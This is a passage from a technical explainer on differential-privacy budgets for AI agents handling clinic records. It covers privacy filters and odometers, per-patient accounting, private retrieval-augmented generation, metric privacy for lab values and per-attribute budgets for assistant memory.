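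The proof explains why stopping at a clever moment no longer helps. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, had already shown that simply adding Rényi costs gives a valid filter. Let Z be the running privacy loss, and consider

e^((α−1)Z) / e^((α−1) × costs so far).

This quantity starts at 1. By the definition of a Rényi cost, the next release cannot raise its average, whatever has happened so far. It behaves like a gambler's fortune in a game with no favourable bets. The optional stopping theorem implies that no rule for leaving such a game can raise the average fortune above its starting value, so the quantity's average is at most 1 when the exchange ends. Because the filter has kept the sum of the costs at or below the cap, the Rényi cost of the entire exchange is also within the cap.

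Whitehouse and colleagues extend this argument to releases that have their own δ, including procedures that rarely fail but do so completely. They did not extend it to the exact optimum of Kairouz and colleagues, so some of the savings available with a fixed plan may still be unavailable with a filter.

### The price of a running total

An odometer has to be right at every moment, which is exactly what the random walk makes difficult. Rogers and colleagues proved that some extra cost is unavoidable, and Whitehouse and colleagues brought it down to a very slowly growing factor. If V is the sum of the squared epsilons so far, one of their odometers reads

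1.7 √(V (ln ln(2V/v₀) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ))) + V/2,

where v₀ is a starting value chosen in advance, below which the odometer gives no bound. The double logarithm is the price of being valid at all times.

For the hundred counts at ε = 0.1 discussed earlier, V is 1. With δ at one in a million and v₀ set so that the odometer works from the first count, the odometer reads about 6.6, while the zCDP formula for a fixed hundred counts gives 5.8. After 10,000 such counts the odometer reads 112, and the formula for that fixed number gives 103. A second odometer, which can be tuned to give a tighter bound around a chosen point, reads about 6.2 at the hundredth count. No odometer is best at every point, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later.

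Odometers also require each release to meet a stricter condition than (ε, δ)-privacy. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that the privacy loss from each release stays below its ε except with probability δ. Some (ε, δ)-private procedures don't meet this condition, and the general method for converting them doubles ε. When δ = 0, as with the clinic's Laplace counts, the two conditions are the same.

Some researchers disagree about what an odometer reading should mean. Haney and colleagues depart from the original definition and use one under which a reading is meaningful only to someone who set a threshold in advance and would have stopped on reaching it. They compare it to a p-value, which is interpretable only against a significance level chosen in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues find the original definition more natural. Under either definition, a clinic that only monitors the reading has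 not promised its patients any limit on the final total. It needs a filter to make that promise, though an odometer would be useful during a trial period, when nobody yet knows how much of the privacy budget an agent will use.

### Charging only the patients a release uses

The filters described so far keep one running total of privacy loss for everyone. A count of patients with a rare disease adds 0.1 to that total, even though nearly all patients had no effect on the count. Feldman and Zrnic keep a separate total for each person and increase it only according to that person's own possible effect on the answer. With Laplace noise of scale 10, the query adds 0.1 to the total of each patient it counts and nothing to anyone else's.

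Before each release, the procedure calculates what every patient's total privacy loss would be. It leaves out anyone whose total would exceed the cap and computes the answer from the rest. Suppose the agent takes noisy counts for 500 rare diseases, choosing each disease after seeing the previous answers. A single shared account with a cap of 1 would allow ten of these counts in total, while individual accounts let each patient appear in ten. If Lopez has three of the diseases, her total privacy loss is 0.3 by the end, and the whole series is still private at ε = 1. This resembles parallel composition, but nobody has to divide the patients into groups beforehand. In retrieval-augmented generation, the same method can add to a document's privacy loss only when a query uses that document.

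The privacy guarantee holds for any number of queries, but the answers become less accurate because they cover only the patients whose privacy budget has not run out. An eleventh count that should include Lopez omits her without any indication. In a clinic, the patients with the most conditions would drop out first, so later counts of serious illness would be too low.

Individual balances also have to stay hidden. If Lopez had 0.7 left before a count of HIV patients and 0.6 after it, anyone who sees both figures knows she has HIV. Noise added to the count doesn't protect her, because the charge is an exact function of her record. An error message saying her account is empty would leak information in a similar way, as would the exact number of patients still active. The shared filter doesn't have this problem, because anyone could calculate its balance from the epsilons alone. In *From One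 Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in retrieval systems, Zhang (2026) similarly distinguishes the cap, which the operator can certify, from the actual ledger, which stays internal. An agent that plans its next question must not see the individual balances either, since its choice of question could reveal them.

Lopez can safely see how much of her privacy budget remains. That amount depends only on her record and on noisy answers the clinic has already released, so she learns nothing more about other patients from it. To keep it that way, Feldman and Zrnic have to deduct the largest effect her record could have in any dataset containing it. Deducting her effect on the actual dataset would use less of her budget, but the remaining amount would then depend on other people's records. Removing her could also change who else drops out, so leaving her out of a computation would no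 longer be enough to protect her.

### Agents working side by side

Some private procedures answer a series of questions and keep hidden information from one answer to the next. An agent could use one of these, the sparse vector technique, to check every day whether infections on a ward have passed 20. The procedure adds noise to the threshold once, keeps the result hidden, and compares it each day with a freshly noised count. It stops at the first "yes", and the whole series has one fixed ε, however many "no" answers came before. Counting each day separately would multiply ε by the number of days.

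A procedure like this needs a guarantee that holds even when people choose each question based on earlier answers. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A procedure prints a random number between one and a million, and if the next question is that number, it publishes the database. Someone who wrote down all their questions in advance has a one in a million chance of triggering this, but someone who reads the number first can trigger it every time by sending it back.

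Suppose the clinic runs two such sessions at once. An observer can use an answer from the first session to choose a question for the second, then return to the first knowing more than it alone could have revealed. The first session's guarantee covered only observers who talk to that session alone, so it isn't obvious that the losses still add up properly. Vadhan and Wang (2021) first studied this problem in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* and proved that interleaving adds no further privacy loss when every session has δ = 0. For sessions with a positive δ, their bound was weaker than even basic composition. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) closed that gap.

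The proof extends the idea behind the exact optimum in the previous section. The result of one randomised response is enough to simulate an entire private session, including its replies to questions that have not been chosen yet. Several interleaved sessions therefore reveal no more than several randomised responses, one for each session.

Haney and colleagues extended this to filters and odometers. Any valid filter for single releases also works for interleaved sessions, even when the analyst decides along the way which sessions to open and how much ε to allot to each. The filter counts a session's full ε against the budget when the session opens, and further questions within it add nothing to the total. Before this result, privacy libraries such as OpenDP had to stop users from moving between sessions if they also wanted to choose each ε as they went.

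For the clinic, this means one agent can watch for infections while another counts patients for the researcher, and the two can exchange noisy results freely. They need to share one filter, because if each has its own cap of 1, the total can reach 2. The filter also has to process requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents that check the remaining budget at the same moment could both find 0.2 left and both use it.

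### Records that change during the conversation

Most of these results assume that the records stay the same. But a clinic admits new patients every day, and its agent may also change the records, perhaps in response to an earlier answer. Henzinger and colleagues let an observer choose updates as well as questions, in any order and across several sessions. They prove that the ordinary composition bounds still hold and that filters still work.

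Parallel composition is the exception. Suppose the clinic opens a session for each of 1,000 groups of patients, and Lopez's record goes into only one of them. If the data were fixed in advance, the clinic would count the privacy loss of only one session. In the counterexample from Henzinger and colleagues, each session reports after its first record whether it is working or broken. It is broken with probability δ, and a broken session publishes the next record it receives. An attacker who can influence where new records go waits for a broken session and sends Lopez's record there. If δ is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 sessions is broken is about 9.5%, so the attacker's chance of success is almost a thousand times the δ for a single session.

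Sessions with δ = 0 are immune to this attack, and parallel composition still holds for them. A clinic that uses sessions with δ > 0 has to limit the combined δ of all the sessions it opens, including those that never receive Lopez's record. Pure ε-privacy therefore has an advantage for long-running agents that is not reflected in the previous section's totals.

### Every access has to go through the filter

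A filter can count only the releases that reach it. Henzinger and colleagues work out what this requires of a program that handles raw records and runs several private procedures. They call a variable untainted if a private procedure produced it or the program computed it only from other untainted variables. The program may use raw records only as input to the private procedures. It must use only untainted variables to decide which procedure to run, whether to reply and what to put in the reply.

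This condition is hard to meet for an agent built on a language model. Once a patient's file is in the model's context, everything the model writes afterwards may depend on it, including search terms and the choice of the next tool. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) derive a joint privacy bound for an assistant that revises its own prompts and reads from a protected memory, and find that the bound fails when an action consults the raw memory. For example, if a scheduling assistant looks up a medical restriction and then picks an appointment time to suit it, that choice discloses something about the restriction to the booking service, and the bound does not cover this disclosure.

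The filter also needs a reliable ε for each request. Haney and colleagues require that the software be able to verify each procedure's stated loss, for example through a verified value attached to the procedure. A language model's own estimate of how much an email reveals would not meet this requirement.

The clinic can meet these conditions by keeping the language model on the researcher's side of the filter, where it sees only noisy answers and never a record. The agent in the six-step example could work this way, but an agent writing Lopez's referral letter could not, because it has to open her file. After it sent the letter, the filter would still show that none of the privacy budget had been used.

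## The case for formal budgets when an agent answers from many people's records

Many requests to the clinic's agent need an answer in words instead of a count. A doctor might ask what patients on a new drug most often complain about in the first month. The agent would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching relevant notes from the clinic's records and giving them to the language model along with the question.

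A formal privacy budget suits questions answered from many people's records. If hundreds of patients reported nausea, a good answer will mention nausea with or without Maria Lopez's note, and differential privacy requires little more than that. Post-processing a protected answer uses none of the budget, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do with it. In *The case for differential privacy in the age of agentic AI*, Weinbaum and Kamp, both in-house lawyers at the company UKG, cite the unpredictability of agents and call differential privacy one of the strongest answers available.

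Without protection, RAG leaks names even when nobody is trying to get them. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) asked three small models that could retrieve invented patient records 1,000 ordinary questions about symptoms. Patients' full names appeared between 4 and 22 times, depending on the model. When they asked directly who had a given disease, 100 questions produced 81 to 90 names.

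### Voting on each word

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, describe a way to generate a private answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. They adapted it from an earlier system called DPSparseVoteRAG. With 50 notes, it could run like this:

1. The system fetches the 50 notes most relevant to the question and gives each one to a separate copy of the model.
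2. Each copy reads the question, its own note and the answer so far, and votes for the next token.
3. One more copy, which sees no notes, proposes a token too.
4. The system adds noise to the number of votes for the token from step 3 and checks whether about half the copies support it. If they do, it uses that token.
5. If they don't, the system draws a token at random, with odds that rise steeply with the number of votes.
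6. The process repeats from step 2 until the answer ends or its budget runs out.

Removing Lopez's note changes at most one vote, because the next most relevant note takes its place. If each copy reads several notes, the system has to group them at random. If it grouped them by rank, one missing note would move all the lower-ranked notes up a place, which could change many votes.

Privacy loss builds up in step 5. Suppose each drawn token has an ε of 2, half for the noisy check and half for the draw. The chance of drawing a token is then proportional to e^(v/2), where v is its number of votes. A typical vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and almost all of them get no votes, so their combined weight is about 50,000. A token with 40 votes has a weight of 485 million and is drawn nearly every time. A token with 20 votes is drawn about 31% of the time, and one with 10 votes about 0.3%. A token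 that only Lopez's note supports has at most one chance in 30,000 of being drawn.

At this rate, an answer with an ε of 10 can contain five drawn tokens before it stops. Tokens that pass the check in step 4 add no further privacy loss, for the same reason that the infection monitor in the previous section could run for many days at one fixed ε.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes a complete answer from each of 80 retrieved documents and counts how many of the answers contain each word. If a noisy test finds a clear gap between the most frequent words and the rest, the system releases the frequent words as keywords. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the keywords alone, so the privacy budget used does not grow with the number of tokens in that answer.

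They tested this on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and scored each response by its word overlap with the correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 with an ε of 2 per answer, and 25.2 with an ε of 8. At an ε of 1 the test fails more often, and when it fails the model has to answer without any documents. Larger models made better use of the keywords, and at an ε of 3 one with 32 billion parameters nearly matched unprotected retrieval.

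### Temperature and length

Language models usually pick their words at random anyway, and Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, work out how much privacy this ordinary randomness provides. A model gives every possible next token a score and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that changing one record moves any score by at most Δ. Each of these exponentials then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), and so does their sum. The probability of a token is the ratio of the two, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). The privacy loss is therefore at most 2Δ/T for one token and

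2ΔL/T

for a message of L tokens.

With Δ and T both at 1, a 100-token message has a bound of 200. Raising the temperature to 20 would lower the bound to 10, but a token that scored 20 points higher than another would be only 2.7 times as likely, and the text would be gibberish. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the top token and the bound becomes infinite.

Yang and Zhu checked the direction of these effects with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They asked it for the most frequent type of attack in each of two lists of security incidents, which differed in one record, and sampled 250 responses at each of three lengths (2, 5 and 10 tokens). As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2, the answers from the two lists generally became harder to tell apart, and answer quality, by Yang and Zhu's measure, fell. A sample of 250 is too small to catch a rare answer that reveals a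 lot.

The larger problem is that nobody knows Δ for an ordinary model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Aware Decoding* that one retrieved document can move the scores by any amount. A system can enforce a limit by running the model on each document separately, clipping each document's effect on the scores to at most C in either direction, and averaging over K documents. Swapping one document then moves the scores by at most 2C/K. With 50 documents behind each token, the bound on the loss is a fiftieth of the bound with one, so this method gives the strongest guarantee when many records support the answer.

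### From one answer to hundreds

At an ε of 10 per answer, the clinic's first hundred answers would add up to a total ε of 1,000. Zhang calculates that even the best possible composition theorem would lower that total by less than 0.001.

Wu and colleagues were the first to track privacy loss across a whole series of questions to a live document store. Their system, MURAG, uses the individual accounting described in the previous section to give each document a budget that covers M answers. For every question, the system deducts the answer's full ε from the budget of each document whose relevance score passes a fixed threshold, even if the document isn't in the top 50. The total ε for the series is therefore at most M times the ε of one answer, however many questions people ask. In the main tests M was 1, so the system stopped using each document after one deduction.

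Wu and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with about 20 million Wikipedia passages standing in for the private records. They also used 100 patient questions, with about 200,000 patient-doctor exchanges as the records. With a total ε of 10 for each set of questions, MURAG in most cases did better than the same models without access to the records. A method that counts every answer separately against the budget needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to reach similar accuracy.

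The gains over memory are modest, though, and may vanish with a better model. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for MURAG on Natural Questions at an ε of 10. A model with 1.3 billion parameters answered 31% of questions correctly from memory, 39% with MURAG and 60% with unprotected retrieval. Mistral-7B, a stronger model, answered 78% correctly from memory and 76% with MURAG.

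MURAG also does worse when questions overlap. On 400 linked questions from the MQuAKE dataset, only 17.6% of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 78.8% on Natural Questions. Earlier questions had used up the privacy budgets of many of the best documents, and the fixed threshold had needlessly drawn on the budgets of others. The variant MURAG-ADA uses an ε of 1 per question to find a suitable threshold, which raised the figure to 40.7%. If somebody asks the same question twice, the second answer may still be worse. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the model its old answers as extra documents, which uses no more of the privacy budget.

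Zhang estimates how fast a document store loses documents in this way. With M at 1, a document relevant to 1% of questions has a half-life of about 70 questions, and one relevant to a quarter of them has a half-life of fewer than three. Doctors who keep asking about the same new drug would soon lose the notes that mention it.

### Which tokens can go uncharged

Sun and colleagues use less of the privacy budget by consulting the records only when necessary. The model first predicts the next token without any documents. If its confidence is high and rises steadily through its internal layers, the system uses that token. Otherwise, the system runs the model on each retrieved document, clips and averages the changes the documents make to the token scores, and samples the next token from the result.

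Deciding when to skip the records uses none of the privacy budget, because the decision depends only on the question, the public model and text that the system has already protected. The system also sorts the documents into topics beforehand and lets at most five questions draw on any one topic. At a total ε of 1, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 83% on Natural Questions, compared with 79% from memory, 63% with MURAG and 85% with unprotected retrieval. The test had only 100 questions, so the gain over memory is four questions. No topic went over the limit of five in the test, but some probably would at a clinic where people return to the same few subjects.

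Wang and colleagues also count only some of the tokens toward the privacy loss, but their system uses the private documents to pick them. The model reads the retrieved documents and scores the options for the next token. The system adds a lot of noise to the scores when the model's confidence is low and very little when it is high, then adds up the privacy loss for the heavily noised tokens only.

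The resulting ε covers only those tokens and the noise the system happened to use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the other tokens have no formal guarantee, and that ε is not a worst-case bound even for the tokens it covers, because the private documents helped determine which tokens got noise and how much. A model that is copying Lopez's note word for word may be very confident about each next word, and the system would then treat those words as low-risk. The average ε per token also makes longer answers look safer than they are. Between 100 and 256 tokens, it fell by 22% for one model and 34% for another, only because the system counted a smaller share of the tokens.

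The noise does reduce leaks. Wang and colleagues sent 250 prompts meant to extract medical conversations, and with one model their count of verbatim leaks fell from 264 to 127. They describe this as a count of prompts, which can't be right if there were only 250. Adding the same noise to every token was almost as effective, with 135 leaks. The method may be worth using as an extra defence, but a clinic cannot enter the method's ε in a privacy filter as if it covered the whole answer.

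### Paying once for synthetic records

The clinic could instead spend its whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. Mori and colleagues use a language model to write synthetic records, and the agent then answers only from those.

Their method first has a model pick out the main keywords of each real record, and adds noise to the count of how often each keyword occurs. Every common keyword defines a cluster, and each record can join up to L clusters. The system uses a noisy average to remove records that fit their cluster badly. It then has the model rephrase the remaining records of a cluster all together. For each token, it runs the model on every record separately, adds up the clipped scores and samples from the total. The result is one synthetic text per cluster. In zCDP terms, the cost is

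ρ = ρ(keywords) + L · (ρ(removing misfits) + ρ(writing)).

The factor L is there because one record can affect up to L clusters, as with the patient who stayed in three wards. Limiting each record to one cluster removed the factor, but it also put many records under keywords that fit them poorly, which lowered accuracy from 67% to 43% in one test.

Every later answer is post-processing, so the number of questions no longer affects the privacy loss. Mori and colleagues tested this approach with 1,000 questions about 100 fictitious diseases, which no model could know from its training. Without retrieval, all three models scored zero. With unprotected retrieval they scored 85–87%, and with the synthetic records 61–67% at a total ε of 10. A rival system that used an ε of 10 for every answer, or about 10,000 in total, scored 49–67%. These results are better evidence for a clinic than the Wikipedia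 tests, where models already know many of the answers. Names also leaked far less, at most 2.4 times in 1,000 ordinary questions and 1.25 times in 100 direct attempts.

The δ in these experiments was one in a thousand, which is far too high for a clinic with 10,000 patients. The clinic would also have to rewrite its synthetic records as the real ones change. Mori and colleagues note that it could rewrite only the affected parts, but each rewrite requires reading real records again, which adds to the total privacy loss. If the synthetic records leave something out, asking more questions later won't recover it.

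### What a reported ε refers to

The published values of ε are hard to compare. In the survey of retrieval systems, Zhang argues that an ε is meaningful only when stated with the protected unit, the accounting scope and the release boundary, which is the set of things a recipient can observe. The systems described above differ in all three.

| System | Protected unit | Accounting scope | Release boundary |
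|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Wang | One document | One answer | Keywords and answer |
| Wu and colleagues | One document | All answers | Answers |
| Sun and colleagues | One document | All answers, up to five per topic | Text of answers, but not response times |
| Mori and colleagues | One record | Everything computed from the synthetic records | Synthetic records and all answers |
| Wang and colleagues | One retrieved document | Heavily noised tokens in one answer | Those tokens only |

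These systems protect a person only if each person has just one document. As with repeat visits, 20 notes at an ε of 10 each add up to an ε of 200 for the patient, and the δ grows even faster. At an ε of 10 and a δ of one in 10,000 per note, the standard conversion gives a patient with two notes a δ of 2.2, and a δ of 1 or more provides no guarantee. The clinic could merge each patient's notes into one document, but then the agent would retrieve whole medical histories instead of the relevant notes.

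The number of answers an ε covers matters just as much. The ε of 10 that Wu and colleagues report covers a series of answers, while an ε of 8 from Tang and Wang covers a single answer and could add up to 800 over a hundred answers.

The release boundary prevents the agent from showing its sources, a feature many doctors would want. If the agent displays Lopez's note, it produces an output that would have been impossible without her note in the store. Zhang shows that this forces δ to 1, whatever the value of ε. The relevance scores that some search services return are also releases. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) offers a way to add noise to these scores, though its guarantee covers only a single release of them.

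Researchers often test such systems by trying to detect whether a given document is in the store. Wu and colleagues' attack on MURAG at an ε of 10 did no better than guessing, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. The attack scored about 0.6 against unprotected retrieval. But Zhang points out that an ε of 10 would allow a score of up to 0.99995, so the guarantee doesn't explain the result. An ε of 1 would cap the score at 0.73. Zhang found no argument in these papers that 10 is safe enough for real use. The value seems to be common because several of the methods start to be useful at roughly that point.

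### Answers that rest on few records

Mori and colleagues sorted their questions by how many records mentioned the correct disease. With one of the models, accuracy was 79% for diseases in more than 150 records, 64% for 60 to 90 records, 26% for 30 to 60 records, and under 1% for 30 or fewer. The clinic's 41 patients would fall in the 30 to 60 range. The system that counted each answer separately against the privacy budget got every question about the rarest diseases wrong.

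Mori and colleagues accept that differential privacy inherently prevents a system from reliably answering questions about a very rare disease, because reliable answers would reveal that somebody in the records has it. Supporters of the formal budget therefore recommend it for questions that many records can answer and don't expect it to work for looking up one record. This rules out a lot for a clinic with 10,000 patients, because doctors often want to consult past cases precisely when a condition is rare. Hospitals could pool their records to get more cases of each disease, but pooling would not help an agent that needs to know what Maria Lopez is allergic to.

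## The case for formal budgets when an agent shares one person's data with outside services

A clinic's agent might send Maria Lopez's liver test results to an outside diagnostic service for interpretation. A useful reply has to depend on her record alone, so the agent can't protect her privacy by combining her data with other patients' data. Ordinary differential privacy could protect a single test result by adding enough noise to make the agent's message almost equally likely whatever the result was. But at ε = 0.1, the noise would be about ten times as wide as the range of possible results, and the service would learn almost nothing.

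Formal budgets can still work here if they offer a narrower guarantee. One approach adds a little noise to each number so that a recipient can't tell it from nearby numbers. Another hides a single attribute, such as whether Lopez has diabetes.

### Protection that weakens with distance

The first approach uses metric differential privacy, which Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues described in 2013. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two possible values x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

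Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the values. Protection is strong for values that lie close together and weakens as they move apart. If every pair of different values counts as being at distance 1, the definition turns back into ordinary ε-differential privacy.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to medical values. It divides the range of each value into 999 equal steps and measures distance in steps. Its main mechanism draws a noisy value from this grid, and the probability of drawing a given value falls by a factor of e^(ε/2) with each step away from the true value. At ε = 0.1, the noisy value is typically about 20 steps away, or 2% of the range.

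An ε of 0.1 means something different here than it did for the clinic's counts. It lets an observer's odds shift by a factor of 1.1 between values one step apart, 2.7 for values ten steps apart, and 22,000 for values a hundred steps apart. The noise therefore hides small differences in Lopez's platelet count, but not whether the count is normal or dangerously low.

### Adding noise once

The system that Anshumaan and colleagues built, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once, stores the noisy copy and computes everything else from the stored copies. One of their examples is FIB-4, a score for the risk of liver scarring:

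FIB-4 = age × AST / (platelets × √ALT),

where AST and ALT are liver enzymes. A score below 1.30 means low risk, and a score above 2.67 means high risk. Suppose Lopez is 50, with an AST of 45, a platelet count of 250 and an ALT of 36, which gives a score of 1.50. A session might run like this:

1. Before any contact with the service, the agent adds noise to the four values and stores an age of 52, an AST of 41, a platelet count of 262 and an ALT of 40.
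2. The service asks for the AST and receives 41. It asks again and receives 41 again.
3. The service asks for the ratio of AST to ALT, and the agent divides 41 by 40.
4. The service asks for all four values and computes a score of 1.29.
5. An insurer asks for the AST and also receives 41.

Everything after the first step is post-processing, so the privacy loss is fixed at the start, no matter what the service asks, how often it asks, or whether it combines its answers with the insurer's. But the noise has moved Lopez from the intermediate risk class to the low one, so she might miss a follow-up examination.

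The usual alternative is to draw fresh noise for each release. A service can defeat this by repeating a question and averaging the answers, as the researcher did with the count of 41 patients. Questions about derived values can reveal even more. Suppose x lies between 1 and 100 and the service asks for 1/x. Near x = 1, moving x by one step moves 1/x by about 91 steps of its own range. At ε = 0.1 per step, fresh noise on 1/x lets the odds between those two neighbouring values of x shift by a factor of about 9,000, compared with 1.1 for noise on x itself. Anshumaan and colleagues prove that the amplification can be as large as the function's steepest slope, once both ranges are on the same scale.

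RootGuard also has to divide its total budget among the values. If one grid step of a value has width w, the noise averages about 2w/ε, and the resulting error in the score is about |h| times that, where h is the rate at which the score changes with that value for a typical patient. Minimising the sum of these errors for a fixed total ε gives each value an ε proportional to √(|h|w). The values that affect the score most therefore get the least noise and the least protection. In one test, AST received about 41% of the budget for the liver score.

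### Eight clinical formulas

Anshumaan and colleagues tested RootGuard on eight clinical formulas, using the records of 200 men from a US national health survey for each formula. At ε = 0.1, the average error in the final score was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with fresh noise. The error in patients' risk classes was 7.0% with RootGuard and 15.7% with fresh noise, counting a mistake of one class as half an error when there are three classes.

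RootGuard's advantage grew as the conversation got longer. In the table below, k is the number of private values in the formula, and each figure is the average error in the final score.

| Turns | Fresh noise | RootGuard, equal shares | RootGuard, weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| k + 1 | 20.5% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2k + 1 | 20.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| 3k + 1 | 21.5% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

Anshumaan and colleagues call this a double asymmetry, because extra turns make RootGuard more accurate but make the fresh-noise method less private. But extra turns help RootGuard only because the experiment sets its total budget at ε times the number of turns. With ε at 0.1, nine turns give a total of 0.9, so each of the liver score's four values gets an average of 0.225 instead of 0.1. The larger budget cuts the noise by more than half and weakens the patient's protection accordingly.

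This rule makes some sense, since fresh noise would use at least as much budget by the end of the conversation. But if the clinic fixed each value's ε in advance, extra turns would not change the accuracy or privacy of RootGuard's answers. The rule also requires the clinic to know the number of turns before the first question, because the agent draws the noise then. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to fresh noise, because the service in the test uses only the latest copy of each value, when it could have averaged all of them.

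The reconstruction tests are fairer because fresh noise and the equal-shares version of RootGuard both start with the same ε for every value. The attacker knows how the noise works and what values are typical in the population, and looks for the true value that best explains the answers. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's average error with fresh noise fell from 10.2% to 3.2% as the number of queries rose from 1 to 16. With RootGuard, it stayed at 13.2% for equal shares and 11.9% for weighted shares.

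This is the best evidence for adding noise only once. By the same figures, the attacker can already estimate Lopez's values to within about 13% on average from a single noisy copy at this ε.

### The printed guarantee

Anshumaan and colleagues state their formal guarantee as a limit on an observer's advantage in guessing which of two sets of values the agent holds, where 0 means guessing at random and 1 means certainty. Their Theorem 1 limits this advantage to a sum that includes a term of e^(ε × distance) for each numeric value. Each of these terms is at least 1, so if the agent protects even one numeric value, the printed limit is also at least 1 and doesn't restrict the advantage. The proof derives the smaller quantity e^(ε × distance) − 1 but then drops the −1.

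A useful limit is easy to recover. Let x be the sum of ε × distance over all the values. Adding together the two inequalities that Kairouz and colleagues proved for an observer's false alarms and misses shows that the advantage is at most

(e^x − 1) / (e^x + 1).

At ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 for values one step apart, 0.46 for values ten steps apart and above 0.999 for values a hundred steps apart. The claim that further questions cause no additional privacy loss also still holds, because it depends on post-processing and not on the printed theorem.

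### From simulation to a working agent

After simulating the agent in earlier tests, Anshumaan and colleagues ran 21,600 sessions with a real one, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model held the raw values, called the tools that add noise and wrote the replies. The service's software could read every reply. The average error in the final score was 7.6% with RootGuard and 22.2% with fresh noise, close to the simulated results.

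These sessions show that a language model can reliably pass on the numbers a tool gives it. They don't test an agent that decides what to disclose. An agent with raw values in its context could write one into a reply, which would break the guarantee. RootGuard also assumes that software has correctly identified every private value. It adds noise to numbers and encrypts identifiers such as names, but it does not yet cover free text.

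### A separate budget for each attribute

An assistant can't obscure a diagnosis by replacing it with a nearby value, because a diagnosis has none. Suppose Lopez has diabetes and uses a personal assistant with long-term memory. A meal-planning app keeps asking the assistant for dinner ideas. No single suggestion mentions diabetes, but a long series of low-sugar dinners reveals it.

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by giving each protected attribute its own privacy budget. The method requires a list, made in advance, of all the positions in the assistant's memory that could point to each attribute. In the paper's example, positions 1 to 3 could point to diabetes and positions 3 to 5 to debt. The guarantee for diabetes compares two memories that differ only at positions 1 to 3.

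The language model that writes the answers never sees the memory. It receives a "view", which is an instruction about how to answer, such as to give advice suitable for somebody watching their blood sugar. The list of possible views is public and the same for everyone. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The system works out which topics the question involves, such as food or finance.
2. For each topic, it looks up which memory positions to read. This choice can't depend on what the memory contains.
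3. It finds every attribute whose list includes any of those positions.
4. If the read would push any of these attributes over its cap, the system uses a generic view and adds nothing to any total.
5. Otherwise, it scores each view against the memory and draws one at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε × score / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that changing one attribute's positions can change a score. It then adds ε to the total of every attribute from step 3.
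6. The language model writes an answer from the question, the view and the earlier conversation.

Answering a question about an affordable dinner might involve reading positions 2 and 3 for the food topic. Position 3 is on both lists, so the read counts against both the diabetes and debt budgets. If the diabetes budget is nearly used up, the food advice is generic, although a finance view can still draw on the debt budget. Like the privacy filter's refusals, the switch to generic advice reveals nothing further.

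Kim and colleagues prove that this caps the privacy loss for each attribute over the whole conversation, even if the app chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. With a cap of 2, the app's estimate of the odds that the person has diabetes can change by a factor of at most 7.4. If two memories differ in both diabetes and debt, the cap on the total loss is the sum of the two caps.

Each safeguard is necessary. When Kim and colleagues counted each read against only one of the attributes it touched, the ledger showed 2 for an attribute whose true total was 4. Without the cap, the total reached 5.33 after 16 questions.

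### How much tailoring survives

To test the system, Kim and colleagues wrote 320 pairs of invented memories. The two memories in each pair differed in one attribute. They trained a classifier to tell which of the two the assistant had, based on 16 answers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored 0.84 when the model could read the memory directly and 0.79 when a filter also removed revealing text from its answers. With DP-MemView and a cap of 2, the classifier scored 0.49.

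A second language model judged how well the answers suited the user. The average score for tailoring that the memory called for was 0.43 with generic views only, 0.51 with DP-MemView and 0.52 with direct access to the memory. By this measure, DP-MemView keeps most of the memory's benefit.

But the score for tailoring that the memory did not support also rose, from 0.04 with generic views to 0.12, probably because of the random draw. The cap of 2 in this test allows three draws at ε = 0.67 each. At that setting, a system choosing between a view that fits the memory perfectly and one that doesn't fit at all would choose the right one only 58% of the time. When Kim and colleagues had the system always choose the best-fitting view, unsupported tailoring fell to 0.05, but the classifier's score rose to 0.75.

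So some users without diabetes get advice meant for people who have it. Any system with this guarantee faces the same conflict to some degree, because answers that are nearly the same whether or not the user has diabetes can't be closely tailored to diabetes.

The guarantee also doesn't explain the near-chance result by itself. A cap of 2 would permit a classifier score of up to 0.88, by the calculation behind Zhang's limits for retrieval systems. The classifier scored lower than that even against an assistant with no protection.

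The proof's conditions may be hard to meet in practice. It covers assistants that search the contents of their memory for relevant entries only if the search is itself private and counts against the budget. If the list of positions that reveal diabetes omits one, the diabetes guarantee doesn't cover changes to that position. This is a serious problem when facts are spread over several records.

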